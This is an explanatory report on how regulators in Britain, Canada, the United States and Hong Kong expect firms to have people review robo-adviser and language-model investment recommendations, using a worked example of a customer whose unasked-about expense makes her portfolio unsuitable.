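# Human review of AI-generated financial recommendations to customers

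## What is reviewed, and where a person can be placed

In human review of AI-generated financial recommendations, a person checks what software proposes for a customer, such as a savings account, a portfolio or a loan. The check may come before the customer sees the proposal, some time afterwards, or only when something looks odd. Automated advisers, often called robo-advisers, have been on the market for more than a decade. A customer fills in an online questionnaire, and software turns the answers into a mix of funds. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to text, and people now ask them for financial advice in conversation.

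Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice from a human adviser, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. Software could reach many of the rest, but it works from the facts it receives, and the most important one may be missing. Illness, bereavement, debt and caring duties are special circumstances that can make the usual recommendation wrong for a particular customer. Whether a human reviewer discovers them depends on what the reviewer looks at, and when.

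### Information, recommendation, decision

Information is a statement of fact or figures. A recommendation is a statement that a particular product or action suits a particular customer. A decision is the step that commits someone, such as when the customer buys, a manager trades on the customer's behalf, or a lender approves or refuses a loan.

| | Information | Recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
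| Savings | "This account pays 4% and locks the money in for a year." | "Move £10,000 of your balance into the one-year account." | The customer moves the money. |
| Investment | "You have £6,000 of this year's tax-free investment allowance left." | "A portfolio with 70% in shares suits you." | The customer invests, or a manager with authority over the account trades. |
| Credit | "This loan charges 9% a year over five years." | "Take this loan and pay off your three credit cards." | The lender approves or refuses the loan, and the customer signs or walks away. |

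The boundary between the first two columns is less clear than it looks in the table. Under the FCA's *PERG 8.28 Advice or information*, part of its guidance on which activities it regulates, advice needs an element of opinion, and a disclaimer does not remove it. An adviser who tells a customer that an investment is a very good buy has given advice, even if he leaves the choice to her because he does not know her current finances. Facts alone can also be advice if someone selects them in a way that tends to steer the customer towards one decision. By that reasoning, a chatbot that gives advice has still given it if it ends by suggesting that the customer consult a professional.

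British rules also have a narrower category, the personal recommendation. International Adviser, a trade publication, reported that the FCA defines this as a recommendation about a particular investment that is "presented as suitable based on a consideration of the person's circumstances". In the FCA's examples, a website that lets customers filter funds by riskiness is not making a personal recommendation, but one that filters by age, marital status, financial commitments and plans for the family probably is. A website that shows a pop-up box prompting customers to think about their health and finances before they buy is not making one either. So a firm can raise the subject of illness without making a personal recommendation, but it is probably making one if it uses the customer's answer to choose products.

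Under the FCA's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments*, regulated investment advice must relate to a security, a structured deposit or another relevant investment. An ordinary savings account is none of these, but poor advice to lock up savings can still hurt a customer badly.

### What a firm must know

Suitability is the legal test that a recommendation fits the customer's aims, finances, knowledge and ability to bear loss. The FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)*, a chapter of its conduct rules derived from EU law, sets out the British version for most investments. A firm has to find out what the customer understands about investing, how much risk she wants, what the money is for and how long she plans to invest it. Where relevant, it also has to ask about her regular income, assets and regular financial commitments. If it does not get the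 required information, it must not recommend anything. The duty also covers advice to hold or avoid an investment.

The firm must take reasonable steps to make sure the information is reliable, including asking questions that customers are likely to understand and looking for obvious inaccuracies. Beyond that, it may rely on the customer's answers unless it knows, or ought to know, that they are "manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete". The word "manifestly" matters because, unlike a form with a blank in it, a fully completed form does not look incomplete, even if it had no question about illness in the family. A question about regular commitments might not help either, since a single large bill next year is not a regular commitment.

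Britain is also making it easier for firms to ask clients for less information. The FCA's *Simplifying the pensions and investment advice rules* (2026) contains final rules, published on 2 December 2026, for advice that covers a limited need. They take effect on 2 June 2027, and the FCA estimates that more than 200,000 consumers could gain access to limited scope advice or tiered ongoing advice, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026). At the consultation stage, the FCA proposed that advisers consider "sufficient" client information instead of the "necessary" information specified in the existing rule, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on simplifying pensions and investment advice rules*.

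Under the new approach, a firm giving limited scope advice need not review all of a customer's circumstances, but should consider what information is relevant to the advice, according to the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*. The ombudsman, which rules on customers' complaints, will generally not regard this as unfair if the firm explained the limits clearly and followed the rules. A sensible argument for this approach is that a full review costs money and many people now get no advice at all. But relevance is hard to judge in advance. For example, a firm may not see that a partner's illness affects which fund a customer should hold until it learns how much the illness will cost.

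### A customer whose answers fit

In an invented example, a 58-year-old customer with £120,000 tells an online service that the money is for her retirement, that she has owned funds before and that she can live with a bad year. The service recommends a portfolio with 70% in shares, which fits her answers. But her partner is ill, so she will need £60,000 within 18 months, which nobody asked about.

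Suppose shares then fall 30% and the rest of the portfolio holds its value. Her £84,000 in shares becomes £58,800, which with the other £36,000 gives her £94,800. After the withdrawal she has £34,800.

Some of that loss would have happened anyway. If the service had known about the £60,000, it could have told her to keep that sum in cash and put only the other £60,000 into the same mix. The same fall would then have left her with £47,400 after the withdrawal, so the missing fact cost her £12,600. A recovery would not repair all the damage, because to raise £60,000 she has to use up the steadier part of the portfolio and sell £24,000 of shares at the low price. If shares later climb back to where they started, she has about £49,700, compared with the £60,000 she would have had if she had set the cash aside.

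Shares could just as easily have risen, and then the customer would have been pleased and nobody would have noticed a problem. The recommendation would still have been unsuitable, because she could not afford a fall. Such errors are therefore hard to count from complaints or returns.

A reviewer of her case could look for three kinds of error. The first is a false statement, such as advice that she can withdraw free of charge when the fund has a 2% exit fee. The second is a wrong inference from correct facts, as when she reports that losing a tenth of her money would force her to sell and the software still puts 70% into shares. The third is a missing fact, such as the partner's illness.

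Finding them takes different kinds of work. A reviewer can find the exit fee in the fund's documents and the wrong inference by comparing the customer's answers with the proposed portfolio, without contacting her. The reviewer can't find the illness in the file, because her answers and her portfolio are consistent, so approving the portfolio from the file is not careless. To learn of the illness, somebody has to ask her, or something in the file has to look strange enough to prompt a call.

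The categories can overlap. If her bank could see large payments to a clinic from her current account, it would have some evidence of her illness, and overlooking the illness would be closer to a wrong inference.

### Questionnaires and conversations

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, defines robo-advice as investment advice or portfolio management that a firm provides wholly or partly through a client-facing automated or semi-automated tool. This definition covers both questionnaires and chatbots, which are very different to review.

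The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the umbrella body of Canada's provincial regulators, describes a well-designed customer questionnaire in its 2015 *Guidance for Portfolio Managers Regarding Online Advice*. The form uses questions about behaviour to establish how much risk a customer will tolerate, and she cannot continue until she has answered every question. It also checks for contradictions, such as a low tolerance for risk alongside a wish for maximum growth, which she must resolve before she can finish. In most cases, software then assigns her an investor profile and a matching model portfolio.

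Rules-based systems of this sort mostly behave predictably, as Mills notes. Their omissions are predictable too. If the form doesn't ask about upcoming expenses, the system misses them for every customer, and anyone can discover this by reading the form. Adding one question may fix the problem, such as "Do you expect to need any of this money in the next two years?"

A language model working from conversation has no fixed list of questions unless a firm gives it one. The customer writes what she likes, in any order. She might mention her partner's illness in passing, which a form would not have let her do, and the model might follow it up. Or the subject might never come up. Mills adds that outputs can be plausible but incorrect, that similar questions can get different answers, and that a firm may be unable to reconstruct why one customer got a different answer from another. Reviewing a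 conversation is also harder than reviewing a questionnaire, because the reviewer has to read the transcript and notice what is missing instead of working down a known list.

A firm can combine the two by having a language model talk to the customer and then fill in the form. The reviewer then needs the transcript as well as the form, because a remark such as "My husband's not been well" may not fit any box, and a reviewer with only the form would never see it.

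### Five arrangements

A firm can place a person at several points in this process. Mills mentions approval before action, supervision while a workflow runs, and review by exception, and also describes five human roles, from operator to observer. For recommendations to customers, five arrangements cover most cases, and a firm can combine them.

Under the strictest form of review, every recommendation waits until a person approves, changes or rejects it. The Canadian services in the CSA notice worked like this, with a registered adviser checking the software's investor profile and taking responsibility for the portfolio. Such a check can in principle stop any false statement or wrong inference before the customer acts, but reviewers miss things. Mills calls human oversight "not a simple safeguard" because it weakens when reviewers have too many cases, lack the right information or rely too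 readily on the model's output, a habit known as automation bias. Whether a reviewer finds missing facts depends on whether they talk to the customer. At most of the Canadian firms, an adviser always did so before the fact-gathering ended. A firm that reviewed every case without contacting customers would have approved the 58-year-old's portfolio.

Review by exception saves much of the cost of review by holding only the cases that set off a trigger, which is a rule or signal that sends a case to a person, such as contradictory answers or a reported life event. A minority of the Canadian firms used triggers more narrowly. An adviser still reviewed every customer's file, but contacted the customer only when the answers raised a question. Review by exception can stop an error only if the case sets off a trigger and the reviewer then recognises the error. Cases that set off no trigger go straight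 through, including that of the 58-year-old, whose answers are consistent and who has reported no life event because the form had no place for one. Her case would have reached a reviewer if the form had included the question about the next two years and the firm had made "yes" a trigger. The choice of questions may therefore matter more than the reviewers' skill when facts are missing.

A firm can also make a person available when a customer asks for one. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), which has applied since 19 June 2026, gives consumers who deal with robo-advice or a chatbot the right to request human intervention. According to the European Parliament's summary, the purpose is to help consumers understand how the contract would affect their finances. The law firm Hogan Lovells likens this right to the one covering automated creditworthiness checks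 in the EU's revised consumer credit law.

Under this arrangement, no recommendation is held for review. The reviewer can stop any of the three kinds of error, but only if the customer asks before she acts. One advantage is that the customer is the only one who already has the missing fact. But she has to suspect that it matters, and someone who has just answered twenty questions about her finances may reasonably assume that the service asked for everything it needed.

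Sampling means checking a selection of recommendations, usually after they have gone out, to measure how often they are wrong. It cannot stop a recommendation before the customer acts. It can lead a firm to fix a bad question, which protects later customers, and it occasionally helps the customer in the sample. For example, a call to the 58-year-old in the second month would leave her more than a year to move £60,000 into cash, perhaps before any fall in its value. The call is essential because samplers who only reread files will count false statements and wrong inferences but record her case as correct, so the firm's measured error rate will be lower than the true one.

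When nobody reviews individual cases, the firm may still test the system before launch, monitor results in bulk, and build hard stops into the software, such as a block on recommending shares for money the customer needs within two years. A hard stop works before the customer acts and is not affected by fatigue, but it covers only the situations that somebody foresaw. The CSA notice contrasted Canada's services with American ones that might run with little or no involvement from an adviser. People who ask a general-purpose chatbot their financial questions usually have no reviewer either. About 26% of those in Mills's consumer research trust such tools for financial advice, and few realise that the formal routes to compensation will not apply.

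## Canada and the United States: online portfolios with and without an adviser's check

Online portfolio services in Canada and the United States look much the same to customers, who answer questions on a website and have their money invested in a mix of funds. Canadian regulators expect a registered adviser to approve the portfolio before the money is invested, while an American firm can let software choose the portfolio if the advice still meets the firm's legal duties to its customers.

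### The Canadian process

Canada made no special rules for online advice. The CSA's 2015 notice 31-342 covers portfolio managers, firms that trade for a customer without asking her about each trade. They owe online customers the same duties they owe customers who come into the office.

Human review starts before the service has any customers, when the regulator's staff examine the questionnaire, investor profiles and model portfolios that the firm has to file. Catching a missing question at this stage takes little effort, because one reader can fix an omission that would otherwise affect everyone who fills in the form. But the notice doesn't list compulsory questions, so a form could conceivably pass without asking about large expenses in the next two years.

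Once the service is open, the customer fills in a questionnaire, which should explain investment terms and remind her that an adviser is available. If her answers contradict each other, a well-designed system makes her resolve the conflict and also flags it so that an adviser calls her. The call is useful even if she has already resolved the contradiction, because she may have changed whichever answer was easier to change, and the software can't determine which one was true.

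At some firms the adviser then chooses the investments without help from software. Where software proposes them, the adviser must confirm that the software's investor profile reflects the customer's answers and that its model portfolio suits her. The adviser can do most of this from the file. The adviser must also decide whether the firm has gathered enough information, which is harder because it means thinking about what the form left out.

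After the adviser approves the model portfolio, the firm invests the money and trades from time to time to keep the mix of investments close to its target. The CSA also expects a growing firm to have enough advisers to serve its customers, since otherwise each adviser would have less time for each file.

### Calling everyone, or calling as needed

A minority of Canadian firms contacted a customer only when there was a question about her file. Regulators now call this the "call-as-needed" model, a term used in the Canadian Securities Administrators' notice 11-348, *Applicability of Canadian Securities Laws and the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

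Under the 2015 notice, an adviser's "call" can be by telephone, video link, email or internet chat. A firm could therefore contact every customer and still learn little if it only sent a short email asking them to confirm their answers. The 58-year-old whose partner is ill would probably confirm hers, because they are all true. She would be more likely to mention the £60,000 if an adviser asked what might make her need the money early.

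The case for calling only some customers is that calls are expensive. If 10,000 people join a service in a year, half-hour calls with all of them would take 5,000 hours of advisers' time, while calls with only the one in ten whose answers raise a question would take 500. Paying for the other 4,500 hours would make it harder to keep fees low, and low fees are a large part of what these services offer.

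A call-as-needed firm relies on triggers to identify which customers an adviser should call. The CSA specifies one trigger, inconsistent answers, and leaves the firm to devise the rest. A firm might add triggers for customers who plan to invest nearly all their savings or who have just lost their jobs. But every such trigger depends on what the customer has told the firm, so a form like the 58-year-old's would set off none of them. An adviser would notice her case only if she got in touch herself, which customers can always do.

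Canadian regulators treat the two models differently for this reason. In 2015 they put no special conditions on firms that contacted every new customer. A firm that did not plan to do so had to show that it had a satisfactory system for identifying which customers to contact. The regulators might also limit such a firm to relatively simple investments, and they kept that option in the 2024 notice.

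The simple products are mostly low-cost mutual funds, exchange-traded funds (which investors buy and sell like shares) and cash. None of the services in the 2015 notice borrowed money to invest or bet on falling prices. The CSA reasons that most investors can understand a basic mix of such funds, and that an adviser can judge fairly easily whether it suits someone. Limiting the services to simple products protects customers from losing more than they put in or being unable to sell. It does much less for the 58-year-old, who has too much in shares for someone with a large bill coming, because that could happen with even the simplest fund.

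### When the customer's life changes

A portfolio can become unsuitable for a customer within months. The CSA wants online systems to prompt customers to update their information at least once a year, and sooner after a material change. The examples in the 2015 notice are marriage, divorce, the birth of a child, and losing or changing a job. An adviser has to review every change and consider whether the model portfolio is still suitable.

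The examples don't include illness in the family, though they are only examples. The bigger difficulty is that nobody can review a change until the firm hears about it. A customer whose partner falls ill has other things on her mind than her investment profile, and she may not think the illness is relevant to her investments.

The annual prompt is a second safeguard, but it may come too late. A prompt after 12 months would leave the 58-year-old up to six months to move her £60,000 into cash, and shares might already have fallen. The prompt would also need to include a question missing from the original form. If the firm only shows her the old answers and asks whether they are still correct, she can truthfully say yes.

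### What AI may do in Canada

The 2015 notice concerned software that followed fixed rules. The 2024 notice covers AI systems, including ones whose reasoning is hard to trace. In it, the Canadian Securities Administrators give different guidance for different tasks.

| Task | What AI may do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering customer information | Help run the questionnaire or conversation | Monitor the process and correct errors in time |
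| Research and comparison | Search for investments and compare them with the customer's profile | Check the quality of the sources and make the decision |
| Limited automated decisions | Trade within narrow limits, for example to rebalance a portfolio | Set the limits and oversee the system |
| Managing a portfolio with full discretion | Support the adviser | Make the investment decisions |

The regulators do not believe that AI can replace the adviser as decision-maker and consistently meet requirements such as suitability. Part of their reasoning is that managing money with full discretion demands the highest standards of competence and conduct. They base this judgement on "the current stage of development of AI systems", as of late 2024, and accept that their views may change as the technology does.

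Another part of the reasoning is about responsibility, which better AI would not resolve as easily. Canada registers both the firm and the individuals who give advice, and customers rely on those individuals' decisions. If nobody can explain why a system chose a portfolio, the firm may be unable to show that it understood and controlled the decision for which it is responsible. Regulators would also struggle to supervise that decision. Both problems could remain even if the model chose better portfolios than most advisers.

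The regulators asked for comments, including on the role people should have in overseeing AI. The Canadian Advocacy Council of CFA Societies Canada (2025), which speaks for investment professionals, replied that manual review of every output is not the right response to every concern. It preferred controls that become stricter as the risk rises, and suggested that other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. It also urged regulators to let capable firms test more automated services under supervision, because prohibitions "may not age well".

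That is a reasonable position, but the council's view that automated information gathering is relatively low risk looks doubtful for customers in special circumstances. The council's reason is that people would still oversee the later steps, such as the decision on suitability. But an adviser at a later step can't find facts in the file that the automated interview never brought up, so for missing facts, gathering information may be the riskiest step.

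The consultation closed on 31 March 2025. *Applying Securities Laws to AI*, a summary by the law firm Goodmans, described the regulators as still reviewing the responses. In February 2026, the notice's web page at the British Columbia Securities Commission, a CSA member, listed only the original publication, with no new rules or revised guidance.

### How well people check suitability

Canada's approach depends on registered advisers doing their job properly. *Client Focused Reforms* (2025), joint notice 31-368 from the Canadian Securities Administrators and the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization, gives some reason to doubt that they do. Staff reviewed 105 firms, including portfolio managers, investment dealers and mutual fund dealers, to see whether they met suitability rules that Canada tightened at the end of 2021.

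Some firms did not ask customers about their liquidity needs, meaning money they might have to withdraw for near-term expenses. The 58-year-old's service lacked the same information. Other firms collected financial information in bands too wide to be of much use. In the regulators' example, a firm records a customer's financial assets as between $1 million and $5 million, so the adviser cannot tell whether a $400,000 investment is 8% of her assets or 40%.

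Many firms also lacked an adequate way of assessing risk. Canadian rules distinguish risk tolerance, a customer's willingness to accept risk, from risk capacity, her ability to endure a loss. Advisers should assess them separately and normally go by the lower one. The 58-year-old who says she can live with a bad year may well be calm about falling prices, but her capacity is much lower because of the £60,000. Some firms relied on tolerance alone, and others accepted the customer's own estimate of her capacity without checking it against her finances.

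The most troubling finding is that some firms knew a customer had lost a job, retired or divorced and still did not update the customer's information. Some registrants also left contradictions unresolved, such as a risk profile that did not fit the customer's age or finances, although a careful reader can find that kind of error without calling anyone.

Other failings were in the records, where some files contained a checklist or just the word "suitable", with no reasons. These are weaker evidence of harm, since an adviser can think carefully about a customer without writing anything down, but they make it impossible to tell whether the adviser did a real check or only signed off. The regulators now want evidence of a meaningful interaction at each periodic update, and a note that says only "no changes" is not enough.

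Readers can't work out a failure rate from these findings, because the regulators write of "some" and "many" firms without giving counts. The regulators also didn't report on online advisers separately or compare human advisers with software. They found that qualified people with a legal duty to know the customer sometimes fail to ask whether she will need her money soon. If a firm adds an adviser to a poor questionnaire, the adviser may therefore miss the same information as the questionnaire.

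### The American duty

Most American robo-advisers are registered investment advisers, so they owe customers a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. They must act in the customer's best interests and give only suitable advice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2017), the US markets regulator, confirmed that this duty covers robo-advisers but added that firms could meet it in various ways.

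Under the SEC staff guidance reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a firm must make a reasonable determination that its advice suits the customer, but the guidance does not require a person to make that determination for each customer. The staff accept that some services involve little or no human contact, and suggest that those firms explain to customers how much people are involved. For instance, a firm might disclose that its employees oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each account.

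When nobody reads each file, the firm relies almost entirely on the questionnaire to learn about the customer. SEC staff found that some services built a portfolio from a customer's age, income and financial goals alone. Some forms gave customers no space to explain an answer, and some firms had no way for an employee to ask a follow-up question. The staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions produce enough information and whether customers can understand them. When answers are inconsistent, the form could alert the customer, or the firm's systems could flag the case for follow-up.

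The American approach resembles the Canadian call-as-needed model, except that a Canadian adviser reads the file whether or not the software flags it. At an American service, the flagged cases may be the only ones a person sees, and the guidance mostly lists things a firm "may wish to consider" rather than steps it must take.

US regulators knew about the resulting gap early on. In an *Investor Alert*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, warned that a tool might estimate a customer's time horizon from her age alone and overlook that she needs some of the money back in a few years to buy a home. The 58-year-old's situation is similar, but involves an illness rather than a house. An alert like this relies on the customer to notice the mismatch, and few people read investor alerts before opening an account.

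The same Act covers robo-advisers and human advisers, although InvestmentNews' opinion article *Fiduciary double standard gives robos a free ride* (2017) argued that robo-advisers were escaping the standard that binds humans. The complaint has more force as a description of practice. A human adviser who asked a client for her age, income and goals, and then refused to hear anything else, would have trouble defending the resulting advice. However, automated services often aim to charge less than traditional advisers and sometimes accept smaller accounts, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. A customer with modest savings may have no realistic alternative except going without an adviser.

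### What US examiners found

The SEC later examined how these firms were meeting their duties and published the results in November 2021. Nearly all the firms received a deficiency letter, according to *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), an account of the findings by the law firm Dechert. A deficiency letter lists the failings that examiners want a firm to correct.

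Several of the failings concerned the customer's circumstances. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021) quotes the examiners as saying that some firms relied on "just a few data points to formulate investment advice". Some had no adequate procedure for periodically asking customers whether their circumstances had changed. Many did not test whether the software's advice matched customers' objectives, which left them exposed to coding errors and faulty rebalancing.

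Nearly all the firms received letters, but the letters covered much besides advice. More than half of the firms had problems with advertising, and others had misdescribed their fees or mishandled privacy notices. A firm could therefore receive a letter without having given any customer an unsuitable portfolio. The examiners did not estimate how many customers had unsuitable portfolios.

The findings also give some support to reviewing the system instead of individual customers' files. Dechert notes that firms that had adequate compliance programmes and followed them received no citations for portfolio management. Some firms tested their algorithms at least quarterly, often with compliance or portfolio staff working alongside the developers. Such testing can find a coding error that affects thousands of accounts, which an adviser reading one file at a time might never recognise as a pattern.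 It will not pick up a customer's illness unless the testers include test cases with circumstances the form doesn't cover.

Examiners also looked at firms that relied on Rule 3a-4, which protects a firm that manages many similar portfolios from having to register them as an investment company, the legal category for funds. In return, the firm has to treat customers individually, ask for updates on their circumstances and give them access to staff who know their accounts. Some firms gave that access only to customers with larger accounts, while others offered only technical support. Firms do not have to use this protection, so the rule does not give customers a general right to an adviser.

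Dechert objects that regulators are treating the strengths of automated advice, such as its consistency and its ability to serve many customers, as failures to individualise. The objection has some merit, because giving identical advice to customers in identical positions is a virtue. But a form with three or four questions will make different customers look identical, which is the problem the examiners raised in their complaint about data points.

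The American findings closely match the later Canadian ones. Examiners in both countries found firms that collected too little information about customers' finances and failed to keep it current. The Canadian firms had this problem even though registered people made the suitability decisions, so neither software nor an adviser's approval fixes it.

### Enforcement, and AI agents

Unlike deficiency letters, which request corrections, enforcement can bring penalties. According to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), the SEC charged BlueCrest Capital, a hedge fund manager, with failing to disclose that an algorithm was managing a significant portion of clients' assets and was doing worse than its human traders. BlueCrest had told clients only in general terms about "quantitative strategies".

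The charge was about disclosure, so the SEC did not need to decide whether the algorithm's trades suited any particular client. The clients also were not ordinary savers filling in a web form. The case shows that the SEC can charge a firm for hiding what its software does, but it shows very little about software that gives an unsuitable portfolio to someone with a sick partner. That error would be harder to prosecute, because the firm may have described its service accurately and followed its own form exactly.

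Newer programs called AI agents can carry out several tasks in a row without a person stepping in, such as researching investments, choosing one and placing the order. FINRA told its member firms in June 2024 that existing rules apply when they use generative AI, just as they apply to any other tool. The law firm Debevoise concludes that the same holds for agents. A broker's recommendation has to be in the customer's best interest whether a person or a program produced it, and the broker has to supervise the technology.

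An American firm cannot use the fact that AI chose an investment as a defence, but no rule explicitly requires it to have a person review each recommendation. Debevoise still recommends that a qualified professional independently evaluate any AI-generated advice before acting on it, and that a second person sign off in sensitive cases.

### Is review too slow?

Debevoise also sets out the main practical objection to its own recommendation. As AI tools become cheaper and more powerful, they can analyse huge amounts of data continuously and propose trades that are valuable only briefly. By the time a person has read the reasoning and approved the trade, other investors with similar tools may have taken the opportunity.

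This argument is serious for a trader chasing brief differences in price, but much weaker for the recommendations that most households receive. If a £120,000 portfolio is expected to earn 5% a year, each day of waiting costs about £16 on average. Prices might move by far more than that in a day, but the customer doesn't know which way, and a short delay is as likely to spare her a loss as to cost her a gain. The missing fact in the 58-year-old's case cost her £12,600, far more than the expected cost of holding her recommendation for a week while the firm made a phone call.

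The Canadian Securities Administrators accept that AI could make some decisions within narrow limits that take effect without waiting for an adviser to approve each trade, as long as people oversee the system. Their main example is rebalancing. Suppose an adviser has approved a portfolio with 70% in shares, and a customer has £84,000 in shares and £36,000 in steadier investments. If shares rise 40% and the rest stays level, shares become about 77% of the total. Software can sell roughly £10,000 of them to get back to 70%, and an adviser would add little by checking the calculation.

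The arrangement separates two decisions that an autonomous agent would combine. Deciding that 70% is right for this customer requires knowledge of her life and is rarely urgent, while keeping the portfolio at 70% requires arithmetic and sometimes speed. The Canadian Securities Administrators and Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization applied a similar distinction to record-keeping in their 2025 review. They accepted summary records for routine rebalancing into the same securities, but still expected firms to reassess periodically whether each customer's portfolio was suitable.

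One weakness in this reply is that the limits can go out of date. If the customer learns in month three that she needs £60,000, every later trade back to 70% follows the rule but is wrong for her. Faster rebalancing would only keep her closer to the wrong target. Automation within narrow limits is therefore only as safe as the process for revisiting those limits, which brings back the problems with the annual update. Canadian regulators also say that a firm should consult them well before launch, and that using AI directly in suitability and trading decisions for customers will be "problematic" unless the firm can explain those decisions to a high degree.

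### What an automated tool gave investors in India

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, by D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, provides evidence of automation's benefits from an Indian brokerage with more than 800,000 retail accounts. In July 2015 the brokerage introduced a tool that used a customer's existing shareholdings to calculate better proportions and displayed the likely results. The customer could make all the recommended trades with one click or ignore them.

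The tool used mean-variance optimisation, a method that the economist Harry Markowitz developed in the 1950s. It looks for the mix of investments with the least variance, a measure of how widely returns swing, for a given expected return. With two shares, the variance of the portfolio is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

where w is the proportion in the first share, σ₁ and σ₂ are the volatilities of the two shares (the square roots of their variances), and ρ is the correlation between them. If each share has a volatility of 30% and the customer splits her money equally, the portfolio's volatility is about 26% when the correlation is 0.5, and about 21% when it is zero. She has reduced her risk without choosing safer shares, because the two don't always fall together. With many shares the calculation is tedious for a person and trivial for a computer.

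Customers who had held few different shares gained the most. After using the tool, they held over 80% more stocks, and their portfolios' volatility fell by more than half. Their trades also performed better on average. For customers who were already well diversified, volatility barely fell and performance did not improve, but they traded more and paid much higher fees. A human adviser might have helped them by telling them that they didn't need to make these changes.

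The tool also seems to have reduced some common mistakes among both groups, such as selling winning shares too early while holding on to losers, and buying whatever had recently gone up. People who choose to use such a tool may differ from those who don't, so the researchers compared customers who answered a phone call with customers who missed it, which is partly a matter of luck. The before-and-after figures for the least diversified customers should be read with more caution, because people who start at an extreme often move towards the average anyway, though a halving of volatility is a large change to explain that way.

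The gains in diversification were real, and they came without an adviser approving each recommendation. But a computer can assess diversification from the account itself. The tool worked from the customer's holdings, and the researchers do not mention any questions about illness, debts or a bill due next year. A better-diversified portfolio of shares can still be the wrong place for money the customer needs in six months, and she had to judge that herself when she decided whether to click.

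D'Acunto and colleagues also found that customers spent more time on the phone with human advisers after adopting the tool. The researchers were still working out what the calls were about. The tool may have given customers something specific to ask about, and a conversation about a proposed trade might well lead to a discussion of what the money is for.

### Comparing the two regimes

The Canadian reviews and the SEC's examinations covered how firms behaved, and neither compared customers' outcomes under the two countries' rules. The Indian study followed customers, but at a single brokerage where they made the final decision themselves. This evidence does not settle whether an adviser's approval of their portfolios makes Canadian investors better off.

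Comparing average returns would not show the effect of the adviser's check either. Imagine that a missing fact would cost two in every hundred customers £12,600 each, and that advisers in one country find every such case while software in the other finds none. The average difference would be £252 per customer, or about 0.2% of a £120,000 portfolio. A slightly higher fee or a slightly different proportion of shares would hide it. Researchers would instead need to follow customers who had to withdraw a large sum soon after investing, and find out how much of that money was in shares when they needed it.

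## Hong Kong: checking AI-written recommendations before investors see them

Hong Kong's markets regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), expects a person to read a recommendation written by a language model before the client sees it. Its requirements for these models are in *Use of generative AI language models*, a circular of 12 November 2024 reprinted in ComplianceDirect's newsletter. Canada's 2015 notice dealt instead with software that matches customers to ready-made portfolios.

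### Which firms and models the circular covers

The circular applies to licensed corporations, firms with an SFC licence for activities such as advising on securities or managing assets. It covers any language model they use in that business, whether they built it, bought it, got it from a sister company or downloaded it free. It does not cover online questionnaires that follow fixed rules. It also does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that an investor consults on her own, unless a licensed firm offers the service.

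A firm must meet more requirements if it alters the model. A firm that only adjusts a finished product's settings, such as how much the replies vary, is exempt from the requirements on model development but must still validate and monitor the product. A firm that trains the model further on its own data, or connects it to a library of fund documents, counts as a developer. Where practicable, it should have one group of staff build the system and another approve it.

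Firms can match their controls to the risk. The SFC generally treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk because faulty output may lead firms to recommend "unsuitable financial products" or misinform investors. Although these concerns include suitability, most of the extra measures the SFC requires are about accuracy.

### What a high-risk use requires

The firm has to validate the model before launch and again after any material change. Its tests should cover the whole process, from the client's input to the output she sees, including any document search or filter. For a high-risk use, the firm must improve the model's factual accuracy until it is good enough for the purpose.

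The firm must also test whether the output changes when the wording of a question changes. One client might write "I can live with a bad year" and another "One poor year wouldn't worry me." If the first gets 70% in shares and the second 40%, the recommendation depends on phrasing, and a reviewer who sees only one of the drafts can't tell. But these tests keep the facts the same, so they would not show what happens when a client leaves out something important.

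The firm must tell clients every time they use the system that they are dealing with AI and that the output may be inaccurate. It must also follow existing rules on notifying the SFC of significant changes to its business or services, and the SFC encourages firms to discuss high-risk plans with it early. The circular does not add a separate approval process for models.

Finally, a person has to review the output before it reaches the client. The SFC wants testing to continue even with a reviewer in place, because newer models may behave in ways nobody has seen before.

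### What the reviewer has to check

Under the circular, the reviewer's job is to address "hallucination risk" and review the output "for factual accuracy". Hallucination here means a plausible but wrong answer. The SFC also includes under this term a model's tendency to echo a user's opinions whether or not they are correct.

Law firms' summaries closely follow the SFC's wording. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) describes a review for factual accuracy before the licensed firm passes the output on, and Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) covers the same four high-risk measures. The emphasis on accuracy therefore comes from the regulator rather than from lawyers simplifying a broader test.

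Suppose a Hong Kong firm's language model wrote to the 58-year-old customer whose partner is ill. A reviewer might have this draft to check:

| Sentence in the draft | What the reviewer compares it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The portfolio costs 0.4% a year." | The portfolio's fact sheet | True |
| "You can sell on any working day without an exit fee." | The terms of the funds | True |
| "You told us this money is for retirement and that you can live with a bad year." | Her answers | True |
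| "A portfolio with 70% in shares therefore suits you." | Her answers | Consistent with them, but wrong, because she needs £60,000 within 18 months |

The reviewer can confirm the first three sentences in a few minutes. The fourth is a judgement about her life, and nothing in the documents contradicts it. A reviewer who checks facts carefully would approve the draft.

One could argue that "suits you" is also a factual claim, and that a recommendation that is wrong for the client is the kind of plausible but false answer the SFC has in mind. That reading fits the SFC's reason for calling recommendations high-risk. But the reviewer would need to know the client's circumstances to apply it, and the circular contains no instruction to contact the client or even read her file. It calls for suitably qualified people to oversee the model but doesn't specify that the reviewer should be the client's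 own adviser, so a firm could reasonably conclude that a fact-checker in another office is enough.

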